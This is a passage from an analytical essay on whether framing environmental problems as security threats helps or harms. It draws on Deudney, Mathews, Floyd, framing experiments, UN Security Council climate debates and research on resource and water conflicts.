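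Floyd classes the Clinton case as agent-benefiting. The administration had said that environmental degradation threatened the American people, but the policy that followed did not match the claim. Dodd writes in a University of Birmingham profile of Floyd that the policy amounted to little more than the Pentagon dealing with Cold War pollution on its own bases.

Others with different politics had reached a similar view. The Wilson Center's survey cites critics who saw the Pentagon's interest as a way to keep its budget after the Cold War, and adds that some environmentalists hoped to get money from the military. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Green Wars* described agencies as eager to justify their budgets, but admitted that the practical activities were "still fairly limited".

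Floyd is more convincing about who benefited than about what anyone intended. A government may fail to act on its words because it never meant them, or because it lost the political fight. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Greening of U.S. Foreign Policy* calls the administration's environmental performance "lackluster", but describes a White House that put its energy into dealing with a difficult Congress. Gore had also campaigned on the environment for years before he had any office to protect. The White House could have made the claim sincerely and a Pentagon worried about its budget could have taken advantage of it, but treating them as a single agent hides that possibility. The armed forces also weren't the only ones to benefit, since a cleaner base is good for the people who live next to it.

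The Clinton record fits half of Deudney's prediction well. The Pentagon turned environmental security into something close to its usual work of running bases and keeping troops ready. There is less evidence of the other danger, that soldiers would take over environmental policy and run it like a war. Goodman included deterring conflicts over scarce resources in her office's mission, but most of the work officials described in 1995 was clean-up, research and technical cooperation.

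### Disappearance and return

The policy faded after George W. Bush took office in 2001. Floyd observes that the administration stopped treating these matters as security issues and then largely stopped treating them as political issues, which Floyd calls "desecuritisation as depoliticisation". The Copenhagen School had expected an issue that was no longer treated as an emergency to return to open debate, and Buzan hoped that economic policy would take it over. Neither happened to any great extent in this case. Critics of the security label therefore cannot assume that a government that drops it will do the same work better.

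In June 2008, Goodman and other former officials met to discuss a draft of Floyd's book. They agreed that the US government no longer had an office dedicated to environmental security, although parts of it still dealt with many of the same problems (Wilson Center, 2008). That same month, the National Intelligence Council released an assessment of how climate change would affect national security up to 2030. Environmental security was coming back before Bush left office, now with climate change as its main subject. In *Climate Change and US National Security*, Busby (2016) describes how climate change had moved from a distant threat towards an urgent one.

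The new policy was no more stable than the old one. The CIA opened a centre on climate change and national security in 2009 and closed it in 2012. In December 2017, President Trump signed a defence act in which Congress called climate change a direct threat to national security and told each military service to list its ten most vulnerable bases. Six days later, his first national security strategy did not include climate change among the threats.

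President Biden went furthest, ordering agencies in January 2021 to put climate change at the centre of foreign policy and national security. In February 2022 the Army published a climate strategy that planned to halve its net greenhouse gas emissions from 2005 levels by 2030 and to put a small independent electricity grid on every base by 2035. For 2023 the Pentagon requested about $3.1 billion for climate work. Roughly $2 billion of this was to help bases withstand floods, storms and power cuts, so the armed forces were again spending most of the money on themselves. That was sensible, since flooding at an airfield is a military problem, but it does very little to help towns that flood.

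### The second Trump administration

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In March, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap". He ordered officials to remove references to climate change from mission statements. That month, the intelligence agencies also left climate change out of their annual threat assessment. In its November 2025 national security strategy, the White House rejected what it called the "disastrous" ideologies of climate change and net zero.

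Hegseth's instructions made exceptions for assessing how weather affects military operations, carrying out environmental assessments and making bases more resilient. The work that survived largely served the military's own needs, as one would expect from Floyd's account of the 1990s.

The military can withdraw data that environmental scientists rely on. In June 2025, scientists and hurricane forecasters learned that the Defense Department would stop distributing microwave measurements from its weather satellites within days because of cybersecurity concerns. Researchers had long used these measurements to track sea ice. After objections, the department continued the service but planned to end it in September 2026. A civilian agency can also cancel a data service, but it would be less likely to do so for a military reason that outsiders cannot check.

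The security label can't be blamed for the whole reversal, because the administration also cut back civilian climate policy, and the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect in January 2026. Neither the Pentagon nor the civilian agencies could protect their climate work from a president who opposed it. Still, some of the label's supporters had hoped it would put environmental policy above party politics, where defence often is, but it gave very little protection in 2025.

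### The verdict of 2009

In August 2009, CNAS declared Mathews the winner, citing mainly the growing list of environmental duties that the government gave to defence planners. CNAS was not neutral, since it traced the ideas behind its own Natural Security programme to the literature that Mathews had helped to start.

For about fifteen years, the evidence that security organizations suit environmental work looked fairly good. Trump dropped climate change from his first national security strategy, but Congress kept it in defence law, and under Biden the Pentagon had detailed climate targets and requested billions of dollars for climate work. By the end of 2025, however, the executive branch had reversed most of the changes that depended on a president's support. CNAS had written that the definition of national security should keep changing in response to the threats a country faces. In 2025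 the definition changed because a new government had taken office, even though the climate was still warming.

The verdict also had a problem that was visible in 2009. Mathews had asked for civilian reforms, and CNAS summarized most of them itself, but it judged the result by what the Defense Department was doing. In planning for rising seas, the Pentagon has accepted her claim that the environment matters to national security, but it has not carried out her programme. Her proposal to change the national accounts so that economic decisions would reflect environmental losses is much closer to Buzan's alternative than to anything Goodman's office did.

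## Whether the word "security" moves people to act

Even if security organizations are poorly suited to environmental work, the word "security" might be worth using if it persuades the public to accept hardship. In wartime, people put up with rationing, conscription and much higher taxes, and environmentalists wanted some of that determination. Deudney saw the appeal, writing that the national security mentality produces "an enviable sense of urgency" and a willingness to make great personal sacrifices.

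But he expected the urgency to fade. Soil erosion and climate change go on for decades, so the public would probably tire of the emergency long before anyone had finished the work. He preferred to rely on environmentalism's existing motives, such as health and concern for future generations.

### The energy crisis of the 1970s

Deudney used the energy crisis as an example of how alarm leads to bad crash programmes. In 1977 President Carter called the effort to save energy "the moral equivalent of war". Two years later he proposed an Energy Mobilization Board that could hurry large projects past the usual permit procedures. Congress rejected the board but in 1980 created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidize fuel made from coal and shale, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Then oil prices fell, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986 after it had financed only a handful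 of projects.

Synthetic fuels fit Deudney's argument well, but the 1970s energy crisis that prompted interest in them also led to fuel economy standards that outlasted it by decades. In 1975 Congress required carmakers to roughly double the average fuel economy of new cars within ten years, and they largely did. Alarm can therefore be useful even if it fades, as long as legislators pass a lasting law first.

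That works best when the law binds a few companies. In 1974 Congress also imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel, which required every driver to change. Many ignored it once petrol was plentiful again, and Congress repealed it in 1995. Deudney's worry that alarm will fade is therefore more serious for soil erosion than for problems that a government can solve by regulating a few manufacturers.

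### Experiments on climate messages

Since 2010, researchers have tested the effect of security language by giving people different articles about climate change and comparing their answers. They call the aspect that an article emphasizes its "frame". Most of these experiments took place in the United States.

In an early experiment, published in 2012, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave 1,127 US residents an article of about 600 words on the risks of climate change to the environment, public health or national security. Readers clicked on each sentence that made them feel hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, while the security article produced the least hope and the most anger. Among readers who doubted or dismissed climate change, the two sentences that provoked the most anger were both about national security.

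Anger is hard to interpret because a reader may be angry about the danger or at the writer. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, measured support for policy instead. They recruited 1,591 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers are more liberal than the general public. Some read about 300 words arguing that cutting greenhouse gas emissions would benefit national security. Others read a similar argument about the economy, public health or Christian stewardship, and a control group read only a short introduction. About half of all readers then saw a short passage denying climate change.

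The security article persuaded people that cutting emissions would help national security, but it did not detectably increase their support for the cuts. Compared with the control group, its readers rated the effect of the cuts on national security 1.00 point higher on a seven-point scale, or 0.66 points higher if they also read the denial. Someone can believe that a policy would help national security and still think it costs too much. Only the economic article increased support for the cuts. The health article raised readers' ratings of the cuts' effect on health by just 0.36 points, and that increase was no longer statistically significant when they also read the denial.

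The 142-word denial passage influenced general opinions more than the security article did. The estimates by McCright and colleagues imply that it lowered support for emission cuts by about 0.64 points among extremely conservative readers and made almost no difference to extremely liberal ones.

In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, some participants read a security message from the Defense Department, which warned that climate change would "intensify the challenges of global instability, hunger, poverty, and conflict" and promised that the armed forces would adapt. Others read a paragraph from the UN refugee agency about displaced people, or one from the National Academy of Sciences about the evidence for warming. Only some readers of each paragraph saw its source.

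The 1,053 participants then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10. The control group averaged 7.14, and none of the paragraphs raised ratings significantly. Republicans who saw a named source rated it about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans in the control group did. Each version had only about 150 readers, so these estimates are rough. The drop was largest for the National Academy of Sciences, which suggests that Republicans were not reacting to security language in particular. The Defense Department's paragraph was also an odd choice for creating urgency, since a reader could reasonably conclude that the military was already handling the problem.

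### Soldiers and foreign oil

Conservatives responded better when the message came from someone they trusted. Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change?*, showed 1,702 American adults short opinion pieces by either a soldier or a climate scientist, about either national security or environmental harm. A control group read about the history of baseball. Among the strongest conservatives, the predicted share who believed humans cause climate change was 16% in the control group and 38% among those who read the soldier's piece on national security. The share very concerned about climate change rose from 19% to 31%, although the statistical evidence for that increase was weaker.

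Those are large changes from one short article, but support for four climate policies, including limits on power plant emissions and tougher fuel standards, did not change. Motta and colleagues suggest that this may be because the articles did not recommend any policy. They also note that they asked their questions immediately and that people may forget such messages within days. There was some sign that the soldier's environmental article also changed beliefs about the cause of warming, so part of the effect probably came from the soldier rather than the subject of security.

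The content of a security message also matters. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared messages about global instability, threats to particular places and dependence on foreign energy. The energy message had the strongest effect, moving Republicans towards concern about climate change and Democrats away from it. Using it on everyone could therefore lose about as much support as it gained. McCright and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Matthew Lockwood in which an energy security message raised support for renewable energy more than a climate message did, but had no such advantage for energy-efficiency rules or climate aid to poor countries.

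This gives limited support to the people who wanted to apply the word "security" to the environment. Worry about foreign oil belongs to the older idea of national security, in which a foreign state could cut off something the country needs. Renewable energy benefits from that worry because it replaces oil, but a message about oil gives people no reason to protect topsoil or coral reefs.

### Health and sacrifice

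Health is the only one of Deudney's proposed motives that researchers have tested at length. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies of health messages about the environment. Health messages drew more support for environmental policy than economic messages did in all four comparisons. They drew more support than purely environmental messages in six comparisons and about the same in four.

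However, the few studies that compared health and security framing found no difference in hope, in whether people felt able to help, or in what they intended to do. Chan and colleagues report no comparison of the two on policy support, the outcome that matters most here. They could not combine the studies into one average effect because the designs differed too much. Only 8 of the 44 randomized trials met at least three of their five quality criteria, and the others often fell short because the original papers left out details.

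The results also depend on the audience. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* summarizes a study in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, which found that health and environmental messages won more support for climate policy than messages about the economy or migration. But in *Their Economy and Our Health*, Chu and Yang (2020) found that a health message divided American liberals and conservatives more than an economic one did.

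No short message has come close to producing the sacrifices people make in wartime. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. These results are discouraging for Deudney as well as his opponents, because his argument depends on other motives being strong enough to make the security label unnecessary.

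These experiments are limited evidence about the original proposals, because Mathews and Gore hoped the government and the press would provide years of leadership, and participants read only one article. The articles also differ in the facts they present, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of the word "security." The results still make it hard to believe that the word can mobilize people without much other support.

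### Distant dangers and frightening ones

Trenell argued in 2006 that supporters of environmental security took for granted that the word "security" moves people to act. He thought that audiences usually need visible evidence of a danger before they will accept emergency measures. In rich countries, whose people do the most environmental damage, the evidence then was mostly scientific forecasts about other places and later decades. One of his examples is a half-metre rise in sea level, which could displace 16% of Bangladesh's population but would take about a century at the rate scientists then measured.

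Trenell compares this with famine and genocide abroad, which people often know about but do little to stop. He also lists warnings about global warming that, in his view, produced more debate but no extraordinary response. The British government's chief scientist, David King, called global warming as big a threat as terrorism, and Greenpeace projected the words "CO2 KILLS" onto the chimneys of coal-fired power plants.

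The COVID-19 pandemic fits Deudney's argument fairly well. In 2020, people in many countries accepted orders to stay at home within weeks, even though a virus is not an enemy in the ordinary sense. The danger was close and fast-moving, and people could see hospitals filling up. Many also lost patience with the restrictions while the virus was still spreading, as Deudney would have expected.

Other evidence is less favourable to Trenell. Describing climate change as a local problem does not reliably help. In one experiment that McCright and colleagues discuss, emphasizing local effects left attitudes to emission cuts unchanged and made the effects seem less severe. People have also become more worried since 2006. Hough cites a 2021 UN poll of more than a million people in 50 countries, in which over two-thirds of respondents, and a majority in every country, called climate change a "global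 emergency". Governments still did not respond as they had to the pandemic. Disbelief therefore cannot fully explain this, and people who agree that there is an emergency may still reject emergency measures.

Jeroen Warner and Ingrid Boas argued in 2019 that presenting the environment as a security threat often backfires by "instilling a sense of ontological insecurity in the intended audience", a phrase Hough quotes. Ontological insecurity is the feeling that one can no longer rely on the world to stay much as it is. Someone who feels this way can act on the danger, but ignoring it or deciding that the warning is false is easier. Hough adds that alarming language helps opponents accuse environmentalists of exaggeration.

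According to McCright and colleagues, an experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that a dire message about climate change made people more sceptical only if they strongly believed that the world is just. Alarm may therefore drive away part of an audience while persuading the rest. This objection is more basic than Deudney's, because he assumed that alarm would work at first.

### Why governments protected the ozone layer

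Governments did act quickly on one global environmental danger. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying ozone. In 1990 they agreed to phase out those chemicals completely. Scholars disagree about whether security language contributed to this response.

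Marc Levy thought that calling an environmental problem a security threat did not move people to act. As The Wilson Quarterly summarizes his view, the American response to ozone depletion may have been so effective partly because people saw it as a "public health and chemical hazard problem". Less ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer, and officials already knew how to regulate a dangerous chemical. Levy feared that a security alarm would draw more attention to the costs of acting as well as to the danger, making action harder.

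The political scientist Nathan Sears counted efforts to protect the ozone layer as a partial success for macrosecuritization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat to a group larger than a state, in this case all of humanity. In his theory, which also covers rivalry over weapons and AI, such efforts succeed when the great powers agree that a danger threatens everyone and deserves priority over their other concerns. Scientists helped create that agreement about ozone.

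Levy's and Sears's accounts overlap. Levy rejected the label of *national* security, and Sears does not credit it either. Their descriptions of the threat are also compatible, because a cancer that anyone can get is both a health hazard and a danger to humanity. They disagree about why governments acted, and the recovery of the ozone layer doesn't show which of them is right. Sears judges success partly by whether states did enough to reduce the danger, so a treaty that worked for ordinary reasons could look like a success for security language.

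The way governments responded favours Levy's view. Successful securitization should lead to emergency measures, but diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol and national governments ratified it much like any other treaty. The United States had already banned chlorofluorocarbons in most spray cans in 1978, years before anyone knew about the ozone hole. On the other hand, governments took two steps that were unusually bold for an environmental agreement. They signed before scientists had established the cause of the hole, and they restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

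Private records from the negotiations would be better evidence than speeches, because politicians may adopt dramatic language after they have decided. If officials in reluctant governments mostly discussed cancer cases and the price of substitutes, Levy is probably right. Sears would have a stronger case if officials who had rejected the treaty as too expensive changed their minds when they came to believe human survival was at stake. The records might also show that neither kind of language mattered much, and that governments agreed once a few large manufacturers expected to profit from the substitutes.

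Comparisons with other pollutants would help too. Leaded petrol was a health hazard with few manufacturers and good substitutes, and campaigners rarely presented it as a threat to humanity's survival. Governments phased it out slowly. The United States began in the 1970s, while Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The worldwide phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons was largely complete by 2010. Language about humanity may explain some of that difference. But lead mostly poisons people near the traffic, whereas chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer wherever people release them, so each government had a much stronger reason to make sure the others stopped using them.

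## Whether security language sets states against one another

A government that wants to protect the ozone layer has to care about what factories in other countries release. Environmental treaties depend on that concern, but Deudney feared that security language would turn it into hostility.

He begins with the historian Michael Howard, who wrote that a nation's awareness of itself involves feeling different from other communities, and that what it remembers best is usually fighting and beating them. Deudney thought that anyone who borrowed the emotional power of national security might borrow some of this as well. His argument then has four steps:

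1. Security language makes people sort others into friends and foes.
2. Citizens resent foreign damage more than their own, as in his example of Americans and Brazil's forests.
3. Agreements become harder to reach.
4. A government intervenes in a neighbouring country over environmental damage.

Deudney calls the last step an "absurd extreme", but adds that governments sometimes go that far over national security threats. He also points out that existing alliances and rivalries between states do not match who pollutes whom, so old hostilities would often lead people to blame the wrong country.

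In 1991 this argument was nearly all prediction. Since 2007, governments have debated in the UN Security Council whether climate change is a security matter, and those debates give some evidence about the third step.

### The first debates

The Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. If the Council decides that something is a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions and authorize military force.

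Britain called the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. The British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said the issue was not narrow national security but "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world" (UN 2007). She named no enemy, but many governments objected. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, accused the Council of encroaching on the work of UN bodies that represent more countries. China added that the Council had no expertise in climate change.

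Pacific island states wanted the Council involved. Papua New Guinea said on their behalf that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. It asked the Council to keep the problem under review but not to take part in the treaty negotiations. Tuvalu's ambassador, Afelee Pita, came closer to naming an enemy when he described a "warming war" in which the weapons were chimney stacks and exhaust pipes.

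In *Letter dated 15 July 2011 from the Permanent Representative of Nauru*, Marlene Moses (2011) asked the UN Security Council, on behalf of the Pacific islands, to recognize climate change as a threat to international peace and security, request a special representative who would report every six months, and find out whether UN agencies could cope with the effects. She blamed no country and did not ask for sanctions or force. The islands wanted security language because they were losing territory, and her letter shows that a government can describe a danger to its survival without naming an enemy.

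The Council agreed only to a statement by its president. According to the UN, the statement said that climate change could worsen some existing threats in the long run and that the loss of territory to rising seas could have security implications.

Some governments still expected security language to divide states. In January 2019, India's delegate told the Security Council that a security approach "risks pitting States into a competition" when cooperation would work better. The delegate, quoted in *Climatizing the UN Security Council*, also warned of military solutions and of bringing "the wrong actors to the table". Deudney had made almost the same argument 28 years earlier.

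### The veto of December 2021

Germany prepared a resolution on climate and security in 2020 but dropped it when the first Trump administration said it would block the text, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021 with a less ambitious draft. It would have asked the UN secretary-general to report within two years on climate-related dangers in places already on the Council's agenda, and encouraged peace missions to add climate specialists.

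The draft resolution had 113 co-sponsors, more than half of the UN's 193 members. At the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), twelve members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed.

The three countries had sent the other members nearly identical letters of objection, but they stressed different reasons in the chamber.

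- Russia called the proposal "a ticking time bomb". Climate change affects every country, it argued, so anyone could use it as a pretext to put an unwelcome government on the Council's agenda and then interfere in its affairs. It also said that Western states were using the climate to distract from the harm done by colonial rule and military intervention.
- India argued that a few states would end up deciding climate questions without most developing countries, even though many Council members were among the main historical emitters. It accused rich countries of changing the subject because they had not delivered the climate finance they had promised.
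- China said that the path from climate change to conflict was "far from clear" and warned against "securitization of climate issues". It feared that developed countries would gain new excuses for not meeting their obligations.

Kenya had similar worries but voted in favour. It declined to co-sponsor the draft because climate agreements normally rest on consensus, and it asked why governments that had weakened commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier were now so enthusiastic in New York. Kenya said that if the Council was going to deal with wars made worse by climate change, it should also have the courage to deal with the major emitters.

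This is the best evidence for Deudney's third step, since a proposal to treat climate change as a security matter did divide governments that had just reached an agreement in Glasgow. But the objectors mostly argued about who would make the decisions and who would pay, and showed little sign of pressure from citizens angry about smoke from other countries, which was the cause Deudney described. Intervention also comes at the end of his argument, whereas in the Council the fear of it was a reason to refuse an agreement.

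Russia may not have been sincere about this fear, since it invaded Ukraine ten weeks after arguing against interference in other countries. India's objection is harder to dismiss because India has no permanent seat or veto, and would have little say in the Council once its two-year term ended.

India also warned that the draft would undermine the consensus reached in Glasgow. The dispute does not seem to have done much damage to the climate negotiations. In 2022, governments at the annual climate conference agreed to set up a fund for countries harmed by climate change, and in 2023 they agreed by consensus to move away from fossil fuels. Countries have been much worse at keeping such promises than at making them, but that was also true before 2021.

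### After the veto

The Council kept doing practical work on climate change. Its members largely kept existing references to it in peace mission mandates during 2022, although a few governments blocked several new statements. DIIS's *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Danish research institute, counts eleven missions that deal with climate change in some way and finds that China has increasingly acknowledged the risks. In November 2025 China told the Council that it could examine these risks case by case, in conflicts already on its agenda.

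The Council remains deadlocked on the general question. Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes the 2011 statement as still the Council's only product on the subject as a whole, and says that the United States now has strong reservations, as China and Russia do. The Council is also agreeing on less overall. It adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Security language therefore can't be the only cause of the deadlock over climate change.

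DIIS advises supporters not to pursue another general resolution for now. To avoid disputes, it suggests that in some cases they talk about floods, droughts and food shortages instead of "climate change", but it does not suggest dropping the word "security".

### Which states use security language

India suspected that powerful states wanted climate change discussed in the Security Council because they would control it there. Sabrina Arias's *Who Securitizes?* (2022) tested a similar idea. She expected states to call climate change a security problem if this gave them more control over the UN's agenda, whether or not they were in much danger.

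Arias used a machine-learning model to examine all climate change speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. In a summary for Columbia SIPA, she reports that the UN Security Council's permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to present climate change as a security matter. Small island states were 6.4 points less likely to do so. Security concerns made up a little over 15% of the climate debate, and most states did not raise them.

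The result for small islands is surprising, given that they had appealed to the Council. Arias explains that they also care about development, human rights and international law, which might get less attention there. When the Council took up HIV/AIDS in 2000, money and attention increased greatly, but the economic and human rights sides of the epidemic became less prominent. The result also depends on how Arias defines securitization. She writes that governments often mentioned dangers such as rising seas, but not in a way that suggested a role for the Council. An island leader could therefore warn that the country was about to disappear and still not be counted as having securitized the issue.

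Arias's data end seven years before the veto, and her average for the five permanent members doesn't show the disagreement among them. Britain and France have pushed for Council action, while Russia and China have resisted it. Arias attributes this resistance to permanent members' additional concern about the Council's legitimacy, but a theory that can explain both support and opposition is hard to test. She also concludes that most UN members would not want the Council to play a large role. That fits the speeches she studied better than it fits the 113 co-sponsors, although the co-sponsors were asking for only a modest role.

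The study gives some support to the view that the quarrel is about power within the UN. If so, states might avoid much of it by using a different forum. Pacific leaders used a regional one in 2018, when their Boe Declaration called climate change the single greatest threat to the livelihoods, security and wellbeing of Pacific peoples.

Kai He argues in *Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry* that security language can win weaker states attention and money but also draw in stronger outsiders, who bring their own rivalries and take over the agenda. He calls this a "security trap". On this account, security language could involve the islands in other states' rivalries even if the islands named no enemy.

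Some island states still describe climate change as a security issue. ABC News' *UK names a climate security envoy as island leaders warn* (2026) reports that the vice president of Seychelles told a conference in November 2026 that climate action was fundamental to national security and "our very survival". Britain appointed a special representative for climate security at the same conference, after a government assessment that damage to ecosystems could disrupt food supplies and fuel conflict and migration. The two countries mean rather different things by a security threat. Seychelles fears the sea and storms, but when a rich country lists migration among the dangers, its voters can easily start to see migrants as the threat.

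### Resenting other people's pollution

The first two steps of Deudney's argument are about ordinary citizens, so diplomats' speeches are weak evidence for them. The experiments on climate messages aren't conclusive either, because they mostly measured concern about the climate and support for policies. A better experiment would have some Americans read an article that presents deforestation as a security problem and others read one that presents it as a health problem, then ask both groups how much they blame Brazil and how much they blame the United States.

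Governments do resent foreign pollution, but economic rivalry can be enough to produce that resentment without security language. According to the UN, the US delegate said at the Council's meeting in November 2025 that one permanent member produced over 26% of the world's greenhouse gases and undercut its competitors. He could only have meant China. The United States is the second-largest emitter, so his complaint is close to what Deudney predicted, except that he also wanted the Council to go "back to basics" and not deal with the climate.

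Events came closer to Deudney's example in August 2019, when fires spread through the Brazilian Amazon. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the fires an international crisis and threatened to block a trade deal. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, accused him of a colonial mentality. In an article that month, Stephen Walt imagined a future American president threatening Brazil with a blockade and air strikes unless it stopped clearing the forest, although Walt said he was not recommending this.

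The next year Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, offered Brazil money to protect the forest and warned of economic consequences if it did not. Bolsonaro replied that when diplomacy fails there has to be gunpowder. Hardly anyone took this as a serious military threat, but it shows that foreign pressure over a forest can provoke nationalism in the country that owns it. Deudney had worried mainly about nationalism in the countries applying the pressure.

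### Armed force

States have used force over environmental harm. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British waters, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil. The crew had left, and the bombing was not aimed at any government. Two years later, governments agreed on a convention allowing coastal states to act on the high seas against similar dangers.

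A clash between Canada and Spain in 1995 fits Deudney's argument much better. A Canadian patrol ship fired a machine gun across the bow of a Spanish trawler, the Estai, in international waters off Newfoundland, and officers then seized the trawler. Canada said it was protecting a species of halibut from overfishing. Canadian boats had helped destroy the local cod stocks only a few years before, but public anger turned on the Spanish. Spain sent patrol vessels of its own.

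The case gives less support to Deudney's third step. Within about six weeks, Canada and the European Union agreed to stricter inspections and an observer on every ship. Canada was also defending jobs and fish it wanted to catch, so the seizure is hard to blame on the idea of environmental security. Conflicts over water and minerals have the same mixture of motives.

CNAS argued in 2009 that Deudney need not worry about military intervention, because the Iraq war had turned Americans and others against preventive war. It wrote that intervention had become a last resort even against nuclear weapons programmes, so it was much less likely over pollution. This was a fair description of the mood in 2009, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

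Deudney had a more durable reason for doubting that states would use force against a major polluter. He noted that any country with enough industry to do much damage to the global climate is a poor target for military coercion. The four largest national emitters today, China, the United States, India and Russia, all have nuclear weapons.

That reasoning does not cover the countries where his fear is most plausible, those whose forests matter greatly to the climate but that may not be strong enough to deter an attack. Brazil, for example, has no nuclear weapons. An invasion to save a forest is still conjecture, and it would probably be a very bad way to save one, since soldiers would have to control a huge area against the wishes of the people living there.

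## Whether environmental decline causes war

By Deudney's definition, environmental decline would be a national security threat if it regularly led to war. His argument requires the link to be weak in general. Some exceptions would not refute it, since nearly every kind of hardship has contributed to a war somewhere. He wrote mainly about wars between states, while most later research concerns violence within them.

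The debate often confuses shortages of traded goods, such as oil, with damage to ecosystems. Barnett (2000), in *Destabilizing the environment–conflict thesis*, offers a rule of thumb for separating them. If a resource has a price that rises when supply falls, and buyers can switch to something else, a shortage is mainly an economic problem. An environmental problem is the loss of something that nobody can properly price or replace, such as a species. Water and soil are hard to classify because they have both economic and ecological functions. By this rule, a war over oil is not evidence that environmental decline causes wars.

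### Seizing resources

Deudney accepted that states had fought over raw materials. Hitler wanted Germany to be self-sufficient, and Japan, facing an embargo, invaded Southeast Asia for its oil, tin and rubber. But world trade had collapsed in the 1930s, and by 1991 a country could buy what it lacked. The wars in Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan had also shown how hard it is to hold territory against people who resist. He added that industry could increasingly make what it needed from plentiful materials such as iron, aluminium and silicon. As evidence, he noted that the prices of nearly all raw materials had been flat or falling for decades. He treated Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as an exception, because Kuwait had the world's third-largest oil reserves, a tiny army and a neighbour with the world's fourth-largest army.

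Trade has been less dependable than Deudney expected. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year after President Trump met President Xi. Fighter aircraft and missiles also need rare earth magnets, so Deudney was too optimistic when he wrote that dependence on foreign resources no longer seriously threatened a country's military security.

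The United States responded by negotiating and by paying for its own supply. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. Japan had done something similar after China interrupted its supplies in 2010, and over the next decade cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%. Substitution therefore works roughly as Deudney said, but it takes years, while a shortage can close a factory in weeks. Environmental decline did not cause the 2025 shortage. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, and China could restrict them because its companies do about 90% of the world's refining.

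A small armed group can still profit from seizing territory. In 2024 the M23 rebels captured the mines at Rubaya in eastern Congo, a major source of coltan, an ore used to make electronics. UN investigators reported that M23 taxed the trade, that smugglers took the ore into Rwanda, and that Rwandan troops were fighting alongside the rebels. Rwanda denied supporting M23. The rebels wanted Rubaya for its plentiful, valuable ore, which would have attracted them without any environmental decline.

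Matthew's *In Defense of Environment and Security Research* describes Paul Collier's study of 47 civil conflicts between 1965 and 1999, which found a strong correlation between violence and dependence on exporting raw commodities. Collier argued that the fighters either wanted the resources for themselves or needed them to pay for the war.

Wars between states over resources have mostly concerned oil and minerals. Arthur Westing, an ecologist who studied the effects of war, listed twelve twentieth-century conflicts over resources. Homer-Dixon (1994), in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict*, points out that oil or minerals were at issue in ten of them. One of the other two was the "Cod War" between Britain and Iceland, which involved very little violence. The other was the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras, which followed the migration of poor Salvadoran farmers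 into Honduras. Homer-Dixon suggests that states fight less over forests and farmland because these are harder to turn into military power, and because the countries that need them most are often too poor to attack anyone.

### Shared rivers

Deudney thought shared rivers were more likely to bring neighbouring countries together than to cause war between them, although writers who predict environmental wars most often predict wars over water. Using a river on a large scale requires dams and pipelines, which are expensive and easy to destroy, so each country has something to lose if fighting starts. An enemy can also use a large dam as a weapon by breaking it and flooding the people who live below.

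Homer-Dixon considered river water the renewable resource most likely to cause a war between states, but only if the downstream country depends heavily on the river, fears that its upstream neighbour will cut the flow, and believes it is strong enough to prevent this. Egypt and Ethiopia fit this description closely. Egypt gets over 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, and in 1980 President Sadat threatened force if Ethiopia blocked it. Ethiopia began building a huge dam on the Blue Nile in 2011, started filling it in 2020 and inaugurated it in September 2025. Egypt objected throughout, and years of talks failed, but Egypt did not attack. Deudney's argument may partly explain this, since bombing a full reservoir would have sent a flood through Sudan.

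The historical record also supports Deudney. Aaron Wolf and colleagues at Oregon State University collected reports of 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. About two-thirds were cooperative. Only 37 involved serious violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours, and governments agreed 157 water treaties in the same period. Barnett adds the example of the Okavango, where Angola, Botswana and Namibia set up a joint commission in 1994 as tensions over water loomed.

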